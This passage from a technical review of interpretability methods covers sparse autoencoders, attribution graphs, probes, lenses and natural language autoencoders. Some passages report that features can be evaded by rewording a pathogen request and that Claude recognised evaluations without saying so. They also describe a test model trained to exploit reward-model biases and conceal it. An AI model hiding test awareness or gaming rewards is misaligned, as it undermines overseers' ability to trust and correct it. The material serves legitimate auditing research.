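An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAEs could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the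 training data.

Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 even on unfamiliar data. A single SAE feature did much worse. A detector using about 20 features worked well on familiar kinds of prompts but less well on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAE's reconstructions lacked some of the necessary information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An SAE that seems accurate on ordinary data can therefore lose information that matters on other data. This loss doesn't explain the whole failure. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even an ideal dictionary would have no feature for it.

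SAEs did help reveal flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which only the harmless set contained. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues before making their comparison, and this also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and made further work on them a lower priority.

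Researchers have reduced some of the faults by designing SAEs to address them. Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty to remove most of the features that were active on a large share of tokens and often made no sense. They also thought that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, had made substantial progress on absorption. But the Matryoshka design was among the three that recovered less than 10% of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, so a design that reduces one fault may still have others.

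Practical results from SAEs remain mixed. In one test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers tried to control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answered. Directions calculated from differences between average activations scored 84.5, while directions from an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also find that the apparent advantage of SAEs in classifying text can shrink when they are compared with a stronger method.

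Most of these tests favour probes, because the researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it. An SAE doesn't need labelled examples, so it may be most useful for suggesting things that nobody thought to look for. Sometimes finding such things is still far from providing a complete inventory of what a model represents.

### Rewording, and a certified gap

An explanation should also hold when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on SAEs and transcoders for models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen were about pathogens. After a small change in wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and a safety auditor relying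 on them would have let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after each rewording. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share ten features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table combines their results for nine stand-ins (five SAEs and four transcoders), each averaged over the model's layers.

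| Change to the sentence | Average overlap | Lowest and highest stand-in | Features kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.79 | about 15 of 20 |
| All earlier content words replaced by synonyms | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.62 | about 12 of 20 |
| Sentence paraphrased by a language model | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.54 | about 11 of 20 |

Replacing a single word with a synonym changed about a quarter of the strongest features, and paraphrasing changed almost half. Untested rewordings could change more. But dictionary synonyms do not always preserve the meaning in context, so some of these changes may have been appropriate.

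The overlap can fall for several reasons, and only some of them are faults in the SAE. If the rewording greatly changes the model's activations, an accurate SAE should activate different features, and the instability is in the model. If the activations hardly change but the SAE reconstructs them badly, the fault is in the SAE. Near ties between features can also lower the overlap. In the small dictionary above, the vector (1.05, 2) gives feature 1 a strength of 1.05 and feature 2 a strength of 0.97. For (0.95, 2), the strengths are 0.95 and 1.03, so a small change in the vector changes which feature is strongest. Similarly, a feature can drop out of the top 20 even though its strength has barely changed.

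Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the stand-in's error directly. For an SAE, the error is the largest difference between any number in h and the corresponding number in ĥ. In the small example, it is 0.32 for h = (−1, 2). For a transcoder, it is the largest difference between the layer's output and the transcoder's. They looked for the largest error over a region of activation space constructed to contain the activations that the rewordings produce. Searching for activations with large errors gives a lower limit on this maximum, and a program for verifying neural networks proves an upper limit.

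In GPT-2, the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The lower bound rose along with the upper bound, so less precise proofs don't fully explain the growth. At layer 1, the SAE's verified error was below 1, but rewording the input changed the model's residual stream by similar amounts, so an error that size could hide the changes an auditor would want to see.

Ordinary training minimises the SAE's average error on ordinary text, which does little to make it accurate throughout such a region. Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer 6 SAE with a loss that penalises its error over the whole region. The proven upper limit on the gap fell by about 90%. The retrained SAE also used 81% fewer features at a time, 13.9 on average, so its output is shorter to read. But a dictionary can match the activations closely and still lack a separate feature for something that matters, such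 as an unsafe intention.

The features did not become much more stable. Ladner and Althoff could prove only that two or three of the original top 20 would remain under every change within the region, although more may do so in practice. They attribute much of the remaining instability to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the smallest rewordings. This is reasonable, since the retrained SAE follows the model much more closely. But the 21% figure doesn't show how much of the change in features comes from the model, because activations can change considerably without changing the most likely next token. Comparing only rewordings that barely change the activations would give a clearer answer.

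The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time, and the main results concern GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every possible output of one block falls within the region checked for the next. For the layer 6 SAE, the regions they could check were about five times too small.

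## Tracing circuits through a network

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find out which parts of a network produce it and how those parts affect one another. They do this mainly by changing activations inside the network and measuring the effect on its output.

### Patching a pair of prompts

The simplest experiments use two prompts that differ in one respect. Arora and colleagues, for example, traced circuits with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for the verbs "are" and "is". The difference between the two verbs' logits measures the network's preference:

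m = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

Suppose m is 4 for "The parents", which makes "are" about 55 times as likely as "is", and −2 for "The parent". In activation patching, a researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, runs the network on the second, and overwrites one activation with its saved value. The later layers then continue from the altered state. If m rises from −2 to 2.5, the patch has restored three quarters of the preference for "are":

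restored share = (m_patched − m_singular) / (m_plural − m_singular) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A share of 0 means the patch made no difference, and a share of 1 means patching this activation alone restored the whole preference. Patching can't detect anything the network does identically on both prompts, such as recognising that a verb should come next.

Ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how much worse the network performs. If the activation is almost never zero, setting it to zero causes some of the drop simply by giving later layers an input they never normally receive. Arora and colleagues therefore relied mainly on averages. To test a whole circuit, they used the same kind of ratio, with a fully ablated network as the baseline. The ratio should be near 1 when everything outside the circuit is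 ablated, and near 0 when only the circuit is ablated.

### Unused information and backup components

These experiments are necessary because an activation can track a concept without affecting the output. Suppose two activations, p and q, are both 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, but later layers multiply p by 3 and q by 0. A linear probe could read the subject's number perfectly from either. Patching p changes the output by 3, but patching q doesn't change it. Sawant and Krejčí point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that finding information in a layer with a probe doesn't explain how the model uses it.

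An ablation can also make an important component look useless. Suppose component A outputs 1, a later component B outputs ReLU(1 − A), and the network's answer is A + B. Normally B is 0, so the answer of 1 comes entirely from A. Setting A to 0 raises B to 1, so the answer stays the same. The answer falls from 1 to 0 only if B is also held at its normal value of 0.

Something similar seems to happen in large models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to interfere with roughly 3 to 10% of its attention heads. They needed to interfere with fewer than half as many heads when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that when one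 head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts to, but they left closer study for future work.

### Attribution graphs

Patching every component of a large model separately would be slow and would not show how the components connect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates all the connections for one prompt together and draws them as an attribution graph.

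Their method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the features' strengths a_k and the imitation ŷ_k of that layer's MLP output are

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_k = D_(1→k) a_1 + D_(2→k) a_2 + … + D_(k→k) a_k

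where D_(j→k) holds the directions that features at layer j write to layer k. Letting features write to several layers shortens the graphs. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, one prompt about Copenhagen produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. But shortening can also remove real steps. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph can't show this.

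The transcoder alone is not accurate enough. In a small 18-layer model, replacing every MLP layer with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model had predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors used in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This match does not show that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it even with a random dictionary.

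With attention and scaling fixed, features affect one another linearly. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s→t) adds up every direct route between them, including routes through attention heads. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from a "state" feature, and −0.1 from an error term. Its input is 2.5, and without "Dallas" it would be 0.5. If the feature's threshold is 1, the graph predicts that removing "Dallas" will switch "Texas" off.

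Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of each connection and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the table of these values, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

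where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The graphs that remain often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers combine features with similar roles by hand into groups called supernodes.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

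*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas.

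The graph contained both an indirect route from "Dallas" to "Austin", through "Texas", and a direct one. In the indirect route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Both sets of features then activated features that promote "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues then tested it in the original model. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

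The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no reason to expect Sacramento. The measured changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the experiments fix activations before a chosen layer at values that follow from the graph, so some of the agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's output as the most important check.

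"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own rough judgement, and the published examples come from the successes. The researchers say that even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.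 The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of causes than for long ones.

Tracing sometimes fails because the transcoder has not learned the relevant features. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware disguised by odd spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Tracing can also fail because the graph normally shows only active features. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph omits them.

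Researchers outside Anthropic can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers can test the method but not the original findings about Claude.

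### Where attention looks

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out an important part of the computation. In the Aunt Sally example, the original graph showed that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but not why attention picked out that word. Similarly, when Claude correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model identified the right date.

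Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this step. A head gives each earlier token a score, xᵀWy, where x is the residual stream at the token doing the looking, y is the stream at the earlier token, and W comes from the head's weights. If SAEs break x into features with strengths a_i and directions v_i, and y into features with strengths b_j and directions u_j, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

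score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W u_j) + terms for biases and errors

In the Aunt Sally passage, one set of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the information these heads used to find the name, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to features that marked the correct answer, and moving those features to another option shifted the model's choice.

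The scores don't fully explain the attention pattern, because a token with a high score will receive little attention if another token's score is much higher. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that keep other tokens' scores low. The connections through MLP layers are also no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study, because this version of the graph uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders.

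### Circuits made of neurons

A transcoder's error terms arise because it only imitates the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues avoided them by using the model's own neurons. To estimate each neuron's importance, they compared its activation on the two prompts of a pair and multiplied the difference by a gradient:

importance of v = (v on first prompt − v on second prompt) × ∂m/∂v

To compute this gradient, they replaced the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, and then they tested the resulting circuits in the original model. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP layer's outputs, which are the numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had used those outputs, which helps to explain why neurons had seemed a poor basis for circuits.

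In the subject-verb task, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. But starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. In a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed most answers from the capital to the state.

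Finding similar steps in another model with another method makes it less likely that they are artifacts of the transcoder. But Arora and colleagues knew which groups to expect when they chose the 23 neurons, and their simplified explanation leaves out the other 234. Like the original attribution graphs, their method treats attention patterns as fixed.

### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

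The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the network was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

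The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to attend to the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

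Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head applies a threshold to the result. If the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then after ten tokens the average is 2/10 = 0.2 for a list inside a list and 1/10 = 0.1 for a simple list, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the average for the nested list is 2/40 = 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake.

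The explanation predicted an error on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is a stronger test than reproducing the behaviour on the original task. However, they interpreted only three circuits by hand, spent about a day on each, and chose those that looked simple. Even the bracket circuit had extra components, including 48 neurons, that their simplified account leaves out.

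For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its predictions worse. Making the model larger can compensate, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have individual explanations, far more than in dense models.

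A sparse model might help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

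### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing dense network into parts and tries to identify which parts each input needs, rather than looking for patterns in the network's activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, in which each part is a list of values as long as the network's full list of parameters. This required too much computation for all but very small networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced the computation needed in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the main changes, which were to make each part much simpler and to use a learned function to estimate which parts an input needs.

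In April 2026, the approach reached a complete language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix, apart from those that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, as a sum of simple subcomponents and a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

For an input x, the first subcomponent adds u₁ multiplied by v₁ · x. If v₁ is (1, −1) and x is (2, 2), then v₁ · x = 0 and the subcomponent adds nothing. The same formula applies to attention and MLP layers, and a subcomponent in an attention layer can span several heads.

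Training aims for a decomposition in which each input needs few subcomponents and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. Testing every combination is impossible, so Bushnaq and colleagues used random ones and adversarial ones optimised to do as much damage as possible.

The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Keeping only the subcomponents judged necessary for each token raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same loss as the original model had after 12% of its training. This shorter description therefore leaves out a good deal of the model's ability.

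One experiment shows how much the result depends on the choice of ablation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible, first with ordinary ablation and then with random and adversarial ablation. The table gives the probability of "her" for each resulting circuit under three treatments of the subcomponents outside it.

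| Circuit | Others removed | Others reduced at random | Others reduced adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit has an appealing interpretation, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and the other recognises that a pronoun may follow "lost". The circuit passes the ordinary test and even gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, but it leaves out parts that affect competing predictions, and the right combination of those parts can override its prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the research on circuits has this problem. The circuits of Arora and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues passed tests based on average activations, so they too may be missing parts that a stricter test would reveal.

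A harsher test isn't always better, because an adversary can combine tiny, accidental effects that never matter together in practice. A circuit that had to withstand every such combination might include almost everything. Even the full decomposition fails when the adversarial search runs long enough. Its divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness an explanation needs. Their graphs also summarise each interaction between subcomponents as a single number for one prompt, so they don't yet describe how the subcomponents work together in general.

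### Other inputs and longer answers

A circuit for one prompt may not apply to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 150 subcomponents for one prompt. When they changed "princess" to "prince", the new circuit had 160, of which 95 were also in the original circuit in the same positions. The active features can vary even when the output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all 12.

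The researchers made more progress with addition, where they could examine all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude estimates the size of the answer while another works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they give 95. Plotting each feature's activity over every sum also exposed errors in labels the researchers had based on ordinary text. They had labeled one feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, but it detects 6 + 9.

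Long answers are hard to trace because an attribution graph explains one token at a time, but sometimes the graph for a single word reveals a longer plan. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced "rabbit" back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

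Most of the second line would still need its own graphs. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, before any experiments to check the results. Each graph also takes the earlier tokens as given. If a model makes a mistake early in an answer and builds on it, later graphs can show how the mistake affected what followed, but only the graph for the original token can help explain why the model made it.

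## Reading activations out in words

Researchers often want to know only what a model represents at some point, not the whole circuit that computed it. The tools for this range from a weighted sum that detects one concept to a second language model that writes a paragraph about an activation. The more a tool can express, the harder it is to tell whether its output came from the activation or from the tool.

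### Probes and control tasks

To train a linear probe for parts of speech, a researcher collects activations h for words with known tags (noun, verb and so on) and fits a grid of weights A and a list of biases b so that

softmax(Ah + b)

gives the right tag a high probability. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the model unchanged.

A probe may be highly accurate because the activations encode parts of speech, or because they only identify the word and the probe has learned from its labels that "cat" is a noun. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be tagged as a verb every time. The model had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe can predict them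 only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

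On the real tags, the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the probe with 1,000 neurons learns arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

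A probe can look up a word's random tag only if the activation identifies the word, so accuracy on random tags depends on the activation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method partly for this reason. It had found that a probe that looked unselective on a control task looked highly selective on another test.

The control also has to account for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in one model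 and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe can find only the concept its labels define. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers used to put neurons' outputs into words, needs no labels and can return any token in the model's vocabulary.

It improves on an older tool, the logit lens. At the last layer, a model multiplies its residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies W_U to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. This works reasonably well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction.

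Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the later layers do to a small change. On one prompt, the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is a grid of numbers showing how much each entry of the final stream at token t′ would change with each entry of the stream at layer ℓ and token t. They average these grids over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts:

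J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and at the last layer the first one promotes "web" and the second promotes "spider". At a middle layer the roles are reversed, and later layers swap the two numbers. For h = (2, 0.5), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 2 and "spider" 0.5. Here J_ℓ is the swap, so J_ℓh = (0.5, 2), and the Jacobian lens correctly puts "spider" first.

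Averaging over many contexts shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than its effect on one prompt. But if a direction promotes a word in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the lens does not detect either effect.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed the word "spider" at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly the activations pointed along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two amounts without changing anything else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the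 smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer. This makes it less likely that swapping the "spider" direction changed the answer directly because that direction contained a little of "8".

The lens returns a ranked list of single tokens. A phrase such as "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate entries, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly unintelligible. The lens may also work better on some models than on others. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues worked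 mainly with large production models and left open how far their findings extend to small ones.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) released an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. They also adopt the method of passing gradients back through the network from a variant called the R-lens, and filter out spurious tokens. In their tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. It still uses one fixed matrix per layer, so it can't adapt to a direction whose effect depends on context.

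### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and tries to rebuild h. Training lowers the rebuilding error:

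error = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of each activation and becomes more likely to produce the ones that lead to small errors. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor turns one description into (0.8, 0.6) and another into (1, 0), the errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so training makes the verbalizer favour the first.

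This objective doesn't require the text to be readable English. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about while reading a passage. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting style. Together, the two models could explain 30 to 40% of the variance in activations after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80% after the main training.

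The reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, rather than on a private code shared by the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a grader could answer questions from the descriptions alone. During training, scores rose on five kinds of test, though sometimes only a little. For Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying the source text went from 83% to 86%. These tests can be used to compare NLAs, but they don't show that NLAs reveal anything new, because a language model given the text itself would probably do well on all five.

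### Auditing Claude with NLAs

The case for NLAs depends more on what researchers have found by using them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

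In another case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already computed 491 and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as positive if the description of the activations at any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were positive, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work were positive, and both were about designing evaluations.

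Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. But rewriting a prompt also changes its text, and the verbalizer might mention a benchmark because the text resembles one, whether or not that resemblance affects the model. In a second check, they kept the text the same and changed the activations along a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. This shows that the verbalizer responds to the activation, but not that a given percentage corresponds to a degree of belief. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure missed even suspicions that the model had written down.

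For the auditing benchmark, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover the root cause of this behavior. Agents with an NLA succeeded even without access to the model's training data, which earlier successes had depended on. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA also helped agents that had all the training data, but not those that had only the pretraining documents, because a simple search of those documents soon turned up the Oxford study. The NLA did not help agents find many more of the individual biases.

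The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. A description that mentions the study therefore doesn't prove that the audited model was drawing on that knowledge at that moment, though this may not matter to an auditor looking for the root cause.

### Asking questions of an activation

NLA descriptions cover whatever the verbalizer happens to include. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer specific questions about activations instead. The question comes with placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h at an early layer, rescaled to the same length:

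h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

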